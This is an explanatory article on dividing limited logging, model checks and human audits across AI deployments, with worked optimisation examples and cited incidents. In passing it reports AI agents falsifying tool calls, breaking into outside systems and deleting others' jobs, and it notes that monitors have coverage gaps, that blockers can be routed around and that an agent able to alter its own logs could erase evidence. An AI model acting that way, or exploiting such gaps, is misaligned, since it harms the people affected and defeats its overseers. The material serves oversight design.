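# Allocating limited logging, model checks and human audits across AI deployments

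## The allocation problem and what coverage means

Companies that run AI systems at scale check some of what those systems do for signs of harm. Each check covers a run, which is one complete piece of work by an AI system, from the request to the last action. A run may be a two-line answer in a chat window or a day of programming on a company's own servers. The operator can store a record of the run, have an AI model read that record, or have a person read it, and each option costs more than the one before. Deciding which runs get which treatment is an allocation problem, related to older problems such as choosing which tax returns to examine or which containers to open at a port.

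People cannot read all the text that AI deployments produce. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) uses figures published by Anthropic to estimate that the company's most-used internal platform produces 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. Automated monitors, which are classifiers or AI models that score how suspicious a run is, flag about 100,000 of them. People read about 50 transcripts, or at most one in a million. Even a single project can produce too much to read. When OpenAI ran some 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, they generated text that would take one person roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read full-time.

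### Logs, model checks and human audits

The log, which is the stored record of a run, is the cheapest of the three resources but still costs money, and every later check depends on it. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, give the example of a bank that uses agents to sign up new clients. If the bank records every model call, reasoning step and tool use, keeping and processing the data becomes impractically expensive, and other companies hold much of the data and do not share it.

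A missing log can make it permanently impossible to answer a question about an incident. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own document of that name, describes an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started sub-agents, which were also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes that the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record with which to confirm this.

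A second case at the same company ended better because part of the record survived. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, one setting turned off both the blocking of dangerous requests and the logging of flags for traffic from outside contractors. The setting affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges between May 2025 and April 2026, and no flagged exchange reached a reviewer. Anthropic later ran a classifier over the raw transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

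The trusted-model check comes next in cost. In this check, a model that the operator believes is not working against it reads the run. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports OpenAI's estimate that its expanded monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute (the computing power spent on running models) that it monitors. An operator can spend that much compute on checking some of its traffic but may be unwilling to do so for all of it.

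The human audit, in which a person reads the run and judges whether it was harmful, is the most expensive. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a typical arrangement at an AI laboratory, in which an automated monitor feeds a stage that filters and summarises cases for a small team that can handle tens of them a week. Attention limits the team as much as headcount does, so *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer. In such a pipeline, a human audit depends on the model check as well as the log, since people see only what the earlier stages pass on. The operator can reduce the dependence on the model check by sending people some runs at random, but cannot reduce the dependence on the log.

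### One week of runs

The table uses the example of an invented operator whose systems complete 1,000,000 runs in a week. The runs are divided into four traffic classes, and the operator treats all runs in a class alike when it allocates checks. The harm figures give the damage, in arbitrary units, from one unnoticed bad run. For illustration, the last two columns use an assumed rate of one bad run in 100,000 for every class.

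| Traffic class | Runs per week | Harm of one unnoticed bad run | Expected bad runs | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office and chat | 800,000 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Sandboxed coding (in a closed-off environment) | 150,000 | 10 | 1.5 | 15 |
| Production systems | 45,000 | 100 | 0.45 | 45 |
| Training clusters and security tests | 5,000 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 50 |

Office and chat work makes up 80% of the runs and about 7% of the expected harm. Training clusters and security tests make up 0.5% of the runs and 42% of the expected harm, although a bad run turns up there only once every 20 weeks on average.

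The operator has capacity for 50,000 trusted-model checks and 200 human audits a week. Spread evenly, the model checks cover one run in 20 and the audits one in 5,000. Even if the operator used all 200 audits on the smallest class, they would cover only 4% of its runs.

### Three meanings of coverage

When a company says its monitoring covers some percentage of its traffic, the figure may be any of three quantities. The logging rate is the share of runs that the operator records. The coverage rate, in the strict sense, is the share of runs in a traffic class that a given check reads. The detection probability is the chance that a check reads a bad run and flags it. For a single check, this is the coverage rate times the recall, which is the share of bad runs that the check flags among those it reads.

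Activity can easily be logged without anyone reading the logs. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached outside systems during security evaluations, the office of US Representative Casar asked the company whether anyone had collected network logs of the test environments and, separately, who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them. Records can also be incomplete or false. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) draws on an outside investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's internal models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, and found that the agents had falsified tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts reviewed.

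A high coverage rate may also refer to the wrong population. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of traffic lay outside its monitoring, but the Hugging Face incident arose in cybersecurity evaluations, where its monitors of model reasoning did not run. A rate of 99.9% for one kind of work does not show how much of another kind is monitored, and an average over all work can hide a small class with no checks. Anthropic's rates for different kinds of internal traffic, for example, ranged from 100% down to 0.02%.

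Even with 100% coverage, the probability of detection depends on the monitor's recall, the share of bad behaviour it catches. Charnock and colleagues cite a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which monitors with full coverage caught 52% of bad behaviour on average without access to the agent's reasoning and 80% with it.

It falls much further if a flag counts only once a person has confirmed it. Suppose a cheap monitor reads all 1,000,000 of the invented operator's weekly runs, with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate (the share of harmless runs that it flags) of 1%. It flags about 10,000 harmless runs a week and a handful of bad ones. The 200 audits reach 2% of that queue. If the team picks runs from the queue at random, a bad run has a 1.6% chance (0.8 × 0.02) of reaching a person, even though the monitor reads every run. Auditing the runs with the highest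 suspicion scores first raises that chance, by an amount that depends on how well the scores separate bad runs from false alarms.

Most published figures don't include this last number. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, which are transcripts built to contain harmful actions, but not how often those transcripts pass the later filters and reach a reviewer. Pistillo and colleagues call this missing number end-to-end detection efficacy. They would measure it by planting known flaws across all agent activity and counting how many get past both monitors and people. The count would reflect the combined effect of coverage gaps, monitor errors and reviewer errors.

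### The general problem

The operator's choice can now take a mathematical form. Let *i* stand for a traffic class, and for each class let

- Nᵢ be the number of runs in the period,
- pᵢ the share of those runs that are bad,
- hᵢ the harm from one bad run that goes unnoticed,
- ℓᵢ the share of runs that the operator logs,
- mᵢ the share that a trusted model reads,
- aᵢ the share that a person audits,
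- dᵢ the detection probability that results.

The undetected harm U, summed over the classes, is

U = Σᵢ Nᵢ pᵢ hᵢ (1 − dᵢ).

The operator chooses ℓᵢ, mᵢ and aᵢ, each between 0 and 1, to minimize U within budgets of L logs, M trusted-model checks and A human audits.

Σᵢ Nᵢ ℓᵢ ≤ L,  Σᵢ Nᵢ mᵢ ≤ M,  Σᵢ Nᵢ aᵢ ≤ A,  with mᵢ ≤ ℓᵢ and aᵢ ≤ ℓᵢ.

Under the last two conditions, no check can read a larger share of a class than the operator has logged. In the example, M is 50,000 and A is 200.

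The link between coverage and dᵢ depends on how the checks fit together. If the operator draws runs for the model and for people separately and at random, and their errors are independent, then

dᵢ = 1 − (1 − mᵢ r)(1 − aᵢ s),

where r is the recall of the trusted-model check and s the recall of the human audit. Take the 5,000 runs on training clusters and security tests, let the model read all of them with r = 0.8, and spend all 200 audits there with s = 0.9. Detection rises from 80% to 80.7%. Random audits add almost nothing to the catch on top of a full model reading, so an operator that wants its auditors to catch bad runs has to aim them. The independence assumption is generous too, because a run that fools a model may well be hard for a person to judge.

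### Stopping an action and finding it afterwards

The formula for U treats a detected bad run as harmless. That holds if the check comes in time to prevent the damage or if the operator can undo it. A blocking check examines an action before it takes effect and can stop it. An after-the-fact check, which GovAI and others call offline monitoring, reviews the transcript after the actions are finished.

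In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) define a harm window that opens at the first message in which the agent commits to anything harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. In their example, an agent commits to sending a password-stealing email at message 25 and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 1 would disrupt work that is still innocent, and a flag at message 71 would come after the data has gone. They therefore split recall into early, timely and late flags. The monitor's goal is to maximise only the timely share, subject to a cap on the false-positive rate. The window's median length was only two messages in their prompt injection attacks, where a harmful instruction arrives inside a web page, email or other tool result.

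For irreversible harm, the r in the formula should be the timely recall. If a monitor catches 80% of bad runs, but only half of those inside the window, r is 0.4 for data theft and 0.8 for a faulty code change that engineers can roll back. The cap on false positives also matters. Pramod and colleagues set it at 10%, which would give the invented operator about 100,000 false alarms a week, compared with 200 audits.

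An incident that OpenAI disclosed and Pistillo and colleagues retell illustrates the delays in an after-the-fact system. The monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run went on for another two and a half hours. Most of the delay came after detection, and more coverage would not have shortened that part.

When a monitor can block actions, every false alarm interrupts someone's work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one compromise. After a long-running model took unwanted actions in limited internal use, OpenAI added a monitor that reads the whole course of a run. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume the work if the alarm was false. Many blocking monitors stop only single actions, as Pistillo and colleagues note, so an agent can keep looking for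 another way to the same end. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* would let automated rules handle low-risk actions that someone can undo, but still require a person for high-impact, irreversible, external or novel ones.

### Three assumptions about the source of harm

Operators know Nᵢ exactly and can estimate hᵢ. The share of bad runs, pᵢ, is harder to estimate because it depends on what causes the harm and whether that cause reacts to the checks.

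**Chance failures occur at a stable rate.** An agent misreads an instruction, or a careless contractor leaves a wrong setting in place, about as often this month as last. The operator estimates pᵢ from experience and minimises the expected value of U. One model check in class *i* removes pᵢ hᵢ r of expected harm, so the operator first checks the class with the highest pᵢ hᵢ. If all classes in the example have the same failure rate, the 50,000 checks exactly cover the training clusters and the production systems, and the other two classes get none. At a recall of 0.8, this lowers the expected harm from 118 to 42, while spreading the checks evenly over all runs would lower it only to 113.

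Internal auditors already reason in a similar way. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) recommends a risk-based model, in which auditors set priorities by the organisation's risk profile instead of following a fixed rotation. Srikumar and Nguyen complain that companies usually decide what to monitor based on engineering budgets. However, the ranking is only as accurate as the estimated rates. If sandboxed coding runs went wrong more than ten times as often as production runs, the 45,000 checks on production would do more good in the sandbox.

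**The worst case from a fixed list of scenarios.** An operator that does not trust any single estimate can list several sets of rates it considers possible and choose the allocation whose worst result is least bad. Suppose the list holds three bad weeks: 200 bad runs in sandboxed coding, 30 on production systems, or 3 on training clusters and security tests. The table compares the chance allocation with the one that minimises the worst case. In the second, the model reads about 16% of the coding runs and 52% of the runs in each of the two most dangerous classes.

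| Scenario | Harm with no checks | Left by the chance allocation | Left by the worst-case allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bad coding runs | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,745 |
| 30 bad production runs | 3,000 | 600 | 1,745 |
| 3 bad training-cluster runs | 3,000 | 600 | 1,745 |

The worst week improves by 13%, but the other two become almost three times as bad. This is a poor trade-off unless the coding scenario is a serious possibility, and the method does not help us judge whether it is.

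Splitting a limited defence sometimes saves more lives than concentrating it on the likeliest attack. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives an example in which an attacker can choose plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people. The defender can reduce that to 100,000 for one plan, or to 200,000 for either plan by splitting the defence. A conventional analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B and puts the whole defence there. But the attacker may be able to find out beforehand whether B would work, and switch to A if it would not. Defending B alone then saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the defence saves 576,000. If the attacker can research both plans, expected deaths are 342,000 with only B defended and 144,000 with a split defence. If the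 attacker can research neither, defending B alone is better, with 60,000 expected deaths against 120,000. A defender who does not know what the attacker can find out limits the worst expected loss by splitting the defence.

A **strategic opponent** is a person or AI system that knows the coverage rates, but not which runs will be randomly selected, and acts where it expects to do best. The shares pᵢ now depend on the allocation, so estimates from past weeks can mislead. In an extreme example from Brown and Cox, an attacker reads the defender's ranking of five attacks and always picks the middle one, which makes any ranking wrong. If the opponent is planning a single bad run, the operator's problem is to minimise the largest value of hᵢ (1 − dᵢ) over the classes the opponent can reach.

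Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, solved the allocation problem against both chance and an adversary, for defended sites where each unit of resource has a constant effect. The best policy against chance concentrates resources on the sites where they have the most impact, while the best policy against an adversary spreads them to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither policy matches the common practice of allocating in proportion.

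The classes an opponent can reach depend on who the opponent is. A customer intent on misuse may split a harmful project into innocent-looking requests, and would normally have access only to office, chat and coding runs. The chance allocation does nothing against that customer, since it puts no checks on those runs. Moving all 50,000 checks to sandboxed coding would lower the expected undetected harm of a bad run there from 10 to about 7.3. A dishonest contractor can gain more access than the operator intended. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a collection platform to obtain a key to Anthropic's models, including one the company had withheld from general release. They had access to that model for about two weeks.

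A misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, could reach all four classes if the operator uses it for internal work. It may also share blind spots with the monitors that check its runs, as Pistillo and colleagues warn, so the recall measured on ordinary failures may not hold for it. Even at a recall of 0.8, with the trusted model checking every run on the training clusters, a bad run there leaves an expected 200 units of undetected harm, compared with 20 for one on a fully checked production system and 10 for an unchecked coding run. The first 5,000 checks lower the training-cluster figure from 1,000 to 200, and the remaining 45,000 cannot lower it further.

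## Choosing what to log: methods from sensor placement

In the general problem, a log is a single item, but real logs vary in detail. During a run, an agent may call tools, use a credential (a password or access key), start sub-agents, merge code into a shared program and send data out over the network. Recording all of these events is often too expensive, so the operator has to choose which ones to log.

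Engineers face a similar choice when they place a few sensors in a city's water pipes to detect contamination. Their methods apply to logging if we treat each logging point as a sensor and each incident pathway (a sequence of events by which a run does harm) as a contamination event. A logging point covers a pathway if its record would let a later check recognise the incident.

Suppose the invented operator has traced its 118 units of expected weekly harm to five pathways.

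| Pathway | Expected harm | Logging points that cover it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent opens restricted data and sends it out | 45 | Tool calls, credential use, network exits |
| A sub-agent writes harmful code and the main agent merges it | 30 | Tool calls, sub-agent calls, code merges |
| A sub-agent deletes other people's jobs | 20 | Sub-agent calls |
| A program left running contacts outside systems | 15 | Network exits |
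| A chat answer contains harmful advice | 8 | None of the five |

Only the text of the conversation would reveal the harmful advice, so the five logging points together cover at most 110 units.

### Coverage and diminishing returns

Let A be the set of logging points the operator switches on, wⱼ the expected harm of pathway j, and Vⱼ the set of points that cover it. The coverage function adds up the harm of all pathways that at least one chosen point covers:

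F(A) = Σⱼ wⱼ · 1[A ∩ Vⱼ ≠ ∅].

The bracket equals 1 if A and Vⱼ share a point and 0 otherwise. Individually, the records score 75 for tool calls, 60 for network exits, 50 for sub-agent calls, 45 for credential use and 30 for code merges.

These scores do not simply add up, because the records overlap. Network exits add 60 to an empty log but only 15 to a log that already contains tool calls. This is an example of submodularity, the mathematical form of diminishing returns. A function F is submodular if, for any set A contained in a larger set B, and any point s outside B,

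F(A ∪ {s}) − F(A) ≥ F(B ∪ {s}) − F(B).

Adding a logging point to a set raises F at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the first. Coverage functions always have this property, even if some points record a pathway only part of the time, which makes F an expected value. F measures only what the log would contain. Whether anyone notices the incident also depends on how many records the checks read and on the checks' recall.

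The assumption of diminishing returns can fail when a check needs two records together. For example, a network log may show that a file left the company and a credential log may show who had opened it, but neither alone is enough to recognise a theft. A method that adds one logging point at a time may then choose neither, because each is worthless without the other. The operator can avoid this by also treating the pair as a single logging point that uses more of the budget.

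### The greedy algorithm

The greedy algorithm starts with an empty log and repeatedly adds the point with the largest gain until the budget runs out. With a budget of two points, it first adds tool calls, which score 75, and then sub-agent calls, which add 20, for a total of 95. Taking the two points with the highest individual scores, tool calls and network exits, would give 90. The best pair, network exits and sub-agent calls, scores 110, so the greedy choice reaches 86% of the best possible score.

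Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that if F is submodular, is zero when no points are chosen, and never falls when a point is added, the greedy choice reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score for the same number of points. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof, which runs roughly as follows.

1. Let the best set of k points score F*, and let the greedy set after t steps score Fₜ. Adding all k of the best points to the greedy set would bring its score to at least F*, so together they would add at least F* − Fₜ.
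2. By diminishing returns, their separate gains sum to at least that much. At least one of them therefore adds (F* − Fₜ)/k or more.
3. The greedy algorithm takes the point with the largest gain, so each step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap.
4. After k steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of F*, which is never more than 1/e.

For two points, the same argument gives a guarantee of 75%. No algorithm fast enough for large problems can guarantee more than 63% in general unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. P = NP would mean that computers could quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.

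An operator choosing two of five logging points can compare all ten pairs, so it does not need these methods. With 20 points, five for each traffic class, there are still only 184,756 ways to choose ten. The guarantee becomes useful when every internal service has its own logging points, because there are about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose 50 points out of 1,000.

Logging points rarely cost the same, so the natural change to the greedy rule is to pick the point with the largest gain per unit of cost. Suppose records of tool calls cost 4 units, network exits cost 2 and the other three points cost 1 each, with a budget of 3. The ratio rule selects sub-agent calls and then credential use, for a score of 95, which leaves too little budget for network exits. The ordinary greedy rule, limited to points that still fit the budget, selects network exits and then sub-agent calls, for a score of 110.

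The ratio rule has no guarantee of its own, because buying a cheap point of little value can leave too little money for an expensive one of great value. An operator that runs both rules and keeps the better result gets at least half of 63%, or about 32%, of the best score. This is because the ratio rule's choices, together with the first point that no longer fits, would reach 63%, so either those choices or that point alone must provide at least half of that. The ordinary rule does at least as well as that point alone, because it starts with the best single point. Starting the ratio rule from every possible set of three points restores the full 63% but takes much more computation.

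Much of the difference in cost comes from traffic volume. Logging all 5,000 runs on training clusters and security tests covers up to 50 units of expected harm, or 0.01 units per run. Logging 800,000 runs of office and chat work covers up to 8 units, a thousandth as much per run. A detailed log for the smallest class is therefore the first to buy, provided that a record costs about the same in both classes.

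### Water networks and computer viruses

Sensor researchers score a placement by the harm it prevents. In *Efficient Sensor Placement Optimization for Securing Large Water Distribution Networks*, Krause, Leskovec and colleagues studied where to put sensors to detect deliberate contamination of drinking water. They showed that several realistic measures of success are submodular, including the reduction in detection time and the number of people who avoid drinking the contaminated water. They could therefore use fast algorithms with guarantees instead of mixed integer programming, a standard method of exact optimisation.

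Krause, McMahan and colleagues, in *Sensor Placement for Outbreak Detection in Computer Security*, apply the same model to viruses that spread through a computer network. Each scenario i is an outbreak that starts at one machine. For every other machine, the model contains the time at which the virus arrives there, and a set of sensors A detects the outbreak at the earliest of its arrival times, T(i, A). If πᵢ(t) is the loss when detection comes at time t, the placement earns

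Rᵢ(A) = πᵢ(∞) − πᵢ(T(i, A)),

the loss without any detection minus the loss with it.

The formula suits logs that a monitor reads as they arrive. Suppose an agent copies ten files an hour out of the company for ten hours. A network log that reveals the copying after two hours saves 80 files, and a credential log that reveals it after six hours saves 40. Together they save 80, since only the earlier detection counts. Even a complete log saves none if someone opens it a week later, though it may help prevent the next theft.

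If outbreaks happen at random, the operator can weight each Rᵢ by the probability of its scenario and add them up. The sum is still submodular, so the greedy guarantee still holds. Much of the early work on water networks assumed random outbreaks. *Robust Sensor Placement for Detecting Adversarial Contaminations in Water Distribution Systems* (2009) points out that a well-known design competition, the Battle of the Water Sensor Networks, focused on random, accidental contaminations. Someone who poisons a water supply on purpose would instead choose the place the sensors cover worst.

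### Planning for the worst scenario

Against such a person, a placement's score is its result in the worst scenario, minᵢ Fᵢ(A). Each Fᵢ may be submodular, but their minimum usually isn't, so the greedy algorithm can fail badly. Krause, McMahan and colleagues demonstrate this with four sensors in *Selecting Observations against Adversarial Objectives*. In the version below, the scores are additive and the operator can log at only two points. S1 and S2 could be detailed logs of two different systems, and T1 and T2 could be brief summaries that cover both.

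| Logging point | Harm covered in scenario one | Harm covered in scenario two |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | 100 | 0 |
| S2 | 0 | 100 |
| T1 | 1 | 1 |
| T2 | 1 | 1 |

S1 or S2 alone leaves the worst scenario at 0, while T1 raises it to 1, so the greedy algorithm picks T1 first. Adding S1 or S2 would then leave one scenario at 1, while adding T2 raises both to 2, so it picks T2 next. The final score is 2, although S1 and S2 together would score 100. Making the detailed logs, S1 and S2, more valuable widens this gap without changing the greedy choice.

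Krause, McMahan and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm, greedy or otherwise, can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best worst-case score within the same budget, or even a fraction that shrinks exponentially as the problem grows. Their algorithm, SATURATE, therefore matches the best score but may use more points than the budget allows.

1. Set a range for the worst-case score, from 0 up to the score with every point switched on.
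2. Pick a target c in the middle of the range.
3. Cut off each scenario's score at c and take the average over the m scenarios, (1/m) Σᵢ min{Fᵢ(A), c}. Coverage beyond c in one scenario no longer counts, so the average reaches c only if every scenario does.
4. Add points greedily to raise this average until it reaches c. The average is submodular, so the greedy rule works well here.
5. If this takes more points than the algorithm allows, the target is too high, and c becomes the top of the range. Otherwise keep the set and make c the bottom of the range.
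6. Repeat from step 2 until the range is small.

In the example, all four points together score 102 in both scenarios, so the first target is 51. S1 raises the average to 25.5, while T1 would raise it only to 1. The algorithm picks S1 and then S2, which together meet this target and every other target up to 100. Any higher target needs a third point, so the search returns S1 and S2.

When scores are whole numbers, SATURATE uses at most αk points to reach a worst-case score at least as high as the best possible with k points. Here α is 1 + log(maxₛ Σᵢ Fᵢ(s)), where the maximum is the largest total score of any single point across the scenarios. An efficient algorithm with a noticeably smaller α would contradict another widely held belief in complexity theory. The guarantee can be loose. In the example, α is about 5.6, which would allow 11 points, but only four exist and the algorithm needed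 two. In their experiments, the researchers set α to 1, which gives up the guarantee, and still got good results.

One experiment used 50 years of rainfall data from the Pacific Northwest of the United States, with 167 possible rain gauge locations. The goal was to minimize the largest uncertainty at any location. SATURATE did far better than the greedy algorithm. It came close to simulated annealing, a search method with seven settings to tune, and beat it with 30 or more sensors. It also ran five to ten times faster than simulated annealing on the larger problems. SATURATE's average uncertainty was comparable to that of a placement chosen to minimize the average.

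This is a much better trade-off than the one the worst-case plan gave in the three bad weeks of the first section. How much average performance a worst-case plan loses depends on how far the same points serve several scenarios, and the operator has to calculate this for its own case. *Robust Submodular Observation Selection* (Krause, McMahan and colleagues, 2008) extends the method to compromises between the average and the worst case, and to points with different costs.

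### Placements that survive the loss of a log

Logs can also fail, for example when a disk fills up, a software update turns off a recording function, or an intruder deletes files. In their work on computer viruses, Krause and colleagues treat each possible failure as another scenario. If the sensors in a set B fail, the remaining score is F(A \ B), which is also submodular, so SATURATE can handle failures the same way it handles outbreaks. But the number of possible failures grows quickly with the number of sensors that may fail at once.

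*Resilient Monotone Submodular Function Maximization* (Tzoumas, Gatsis and colleagues, 2017) gives a faster method for choosing α points when any β of them may fail. Here α is the number of points, unrelated to the α in SATURATE. The method first takes the β points with the highest individual scores, then fills the remaining places greedily from the rest.

Suppose the invented operator wants three equally expensive logs and expects to lose at most one. The method picks the tool-call log first, then adds the logs of network exits and sub-agent calls. While all three work, the tool-call log adds no coverage, because the other two already cover 110 units. If the operator had only those two and one failed, coverage could fall to 50 units. With all three, losing any one leaves at least 90. An operator that judges logs by what they add when all of them work would cut the tool-call log first.

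The guarantee behind the method depends on the curvature κ, which measures how much the points duplicate one another. It is 0 if every point keeps its full value whatever else the operator has chosen, and 1 if some point adds nothing once all the others are on. The method reaches at least

(1/κ)(1 − e^(−κ)) · (1 − κ)/(2 − κ)

of the best possible score. This is close to 50% for small κ and falls to zero at κ = 1. The operator's example has κ = 1, since a log of code merges adds nothing to the other four. The choice above happens to be the best one, but the theorem promises nothing. Logging systems with deliberate duplicates will often be in this position, so their operators should test the loss of each log directly.

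An intelligent attacker may disable the sensors whose loss would hurt the defender most. Laszka, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos (2015), in *Resilient Observation Selection in Adversarial Settings*, study this case for sensors whose readings are used for statistical prediction. They prove that finding the best resilient placement and finding the best attack on a given placement are both NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This gives defenders little protection, because the approximate methods that work well for them may also work for attackers.

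### Audit points inside teams of AI agents

*BRA-Audit* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, August 2026) applies the placement idea within a single run, in which several AI agents work on a task together. The agents use one another's messages, so one agent's error can spread to the final result. An AI auditor can check some of the messages, so its audits are model checks.

BRA-Audit represents the run as a graph, with messages and tool results as nodes and arrows from each node to those that depend on it. A node's weight is the number of rounds since the last audit of the agent that produced it, multiplied by the number of nodes it can affect, including itself. A node's unchecked exposure is its own weight plus the total weight of everything that has flowed into it without passing through an audit point. BRA-Audit adds up this exposure over all nodes and greedily chooses the audit points that reduce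 the sum most.

In a chain of four messages, each based on the one before and with equal time since the last audit, the weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1. The exposures are 4, 7, 9 and 10, for a total of 30. Auditing the second message removes its accumulated exposure of 7 from both later messages, which lowers the total by 14. Auditing the first would lower the total by 12, and auditing the third would lower it by 9. Auditing the last would not lower it, but BRA-Audit always checks the agent that produces the final result.

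If the auditor finds a problem, the system blocks the affected part, undoes it and runs it again. The auditor reads everything since the previous audit points, so it can catch a bad message from an agent that the scheduler did not select.

Audits have diminishing returns in reducing exposure on a chain, but they may not on a graph with parallel branches. If an early error reaches the final message by two routes, the final message stays exposed to it until both routes are audited. The second audit can then reduce exposure more than the first, so the 63% guarantee does not apply, and the only support for using the method on such graphs is its test results.

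In these tests, Wang and colleagues told 20% of the agents to feed wrong claims, misleading evidence or corrupted results into the work. The tasks were coordination problems from AgentsNet, 150 reasoning questions from BIG-Bench Hard, and an exercise in generating research ideas. On AgentsNet, the average score fell from 0.816 to 0.441 under attack, and BRA-Audit restored it to 0.821. PeerGuard, a method in which agents inspect one another in every round, scored slightly higher, at 0.836. BRA-Audit used 54,500 tokens (small units of text) per task, 17% fewer than PeerGuard. A team that was not under attack and had no audits used 26,700.

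The comparison with random placement shows how much the choice of points contributes. Both methods audited 40% of the candidate points.

| Task | Under attack, no audits | Random audit points | BRA-Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning questions | 0.393 | 0.820 | 0.860 |
| Research ideas | 0.377 | 0.821 | 0.902 |

Random audits alone achieved about 91% of the improvement on the reasoning questions and 85% on the research task, so most of the improvement came from having audits at all, and a smaller part came from choosing the points well.

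Additional audits had diminishing returns. On the reasoning questions, raising the audited share from 20% to 40% improved the score from 0.760 to 0.860, and auditing everything raised it only to 0.893. False alarms on undisturbed runs rose from none at 20% to 4.7% at 40% and 12% with full auditing. Wang and colleagues conclude that 40% is a good balance. That conclusion comes from tests on teams in which a fifth of the agents were corrupt, a far higher rate than one bad run in 100,000, and the corrupt agents did not adapt to the audit schedule.

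Some papers obtain the 63% guarantee by assuming diminishing returns rather than proving them. In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model while each keeps its own data, and some may try to improve their measured results without improving the model. Kim and colleagues choose greedily which participants to audit. Their guarantee requires that the expected reduction in such gaming is zero without audits, never falls when the auditor adds a participant, and has diminishing returns. They argue that many natural models of monitoring meet these conditions. Collusion may not, since two participants' records may look harmless until an auditor compares them. The auditor also has to know, or estimate well, how much each audit would reduce the gaming. The guarantee means little if the estimates are wrong, because it applies to the estimated benefit.

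### Pathways that are missing from the list

All these placement methods assume that the operator can list the pathways in advance and that the pathways do not change in response to the sensors. SATURATE allows for an opponent who sees the placement and picks the worst scenario, but only from the list. If the opponent can find a new route around fixed logging points, the calculated coverage no longer reflects the actual risk, and the operator needs the randomised checks discussed in a later section.

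Accidents can also follow routes that are not on the list. The invented operator's best pair of logs covers 110 of 118 units, or 93%, but those units count only the harm it has thought of. One way to test the list is to remove a known pathway, choose the logs again, and see whether they would still have recorded it. If the operator leaves out the deletion of other people's jobs, three pairs of logs tie for the best score, at 90 units, and only one of them includes sub-agent calls. An operator that had not thought of this pathway could easily have chosen a pair that misses it. The same happens if the operator leaves out the contact with outside systems.

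It therefore makes sense to spend part of the budget on broad records that do not depend on any particular pathway. Anthropic could search its contractors' conversations after the event only because it had kept the raw transcripts. Broad records take up space and may contain private data, but the operator can delete most of them after a fixed period and keep the detailed logs of dangerous work for longer.

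Logs must also be out of the monitored agent's reach, because an agent that can change or stop its own logs can remove the evidence that every later check depends on. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a researcher who stood in for an AI model inside Anthropic and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. METR thinks this would be very hard for current models, whose planning the monitors would also see.

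### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

For some systems, the law partly decides what to log. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets logging duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or act as safety components in certain products. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists the Act as in force, but these duties do not apply yet.

Article 12 requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help identify when the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, and must support monitoring by its provider and the organisation that uses it. Articles 19 and 26 require both to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

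The high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, and in August 2027 for products under Annex I. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and users of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

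Most of the hypothetical operator's work, such as coding and running training clusters, would probably fall outside the high-risk category. But if its office systems also ranked job applicants, it would have to log those runs even though they score low on expected harm per record. The operator can meet this requirement by switching on the required logging points first, then using the greedy algorithm to allocate the rest of the budget.

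## Dividing a random sample of audits across risk levels

Once the logs are in place, the invented operator has to decide which 200 runs its people will read each week. It may want a random sample to estimate how often bad runs occur, for example to learn whether a new model behaves worse than the last, or to catch at least one bad run so that engineers can look for the cause. A sample that suits one aim can be poor for the other. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) makes the same distinction for tests of language models, and seeks ways to choose which prompts to test more without first estimating how often each one fails.

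### Estimating how often bad runs occur

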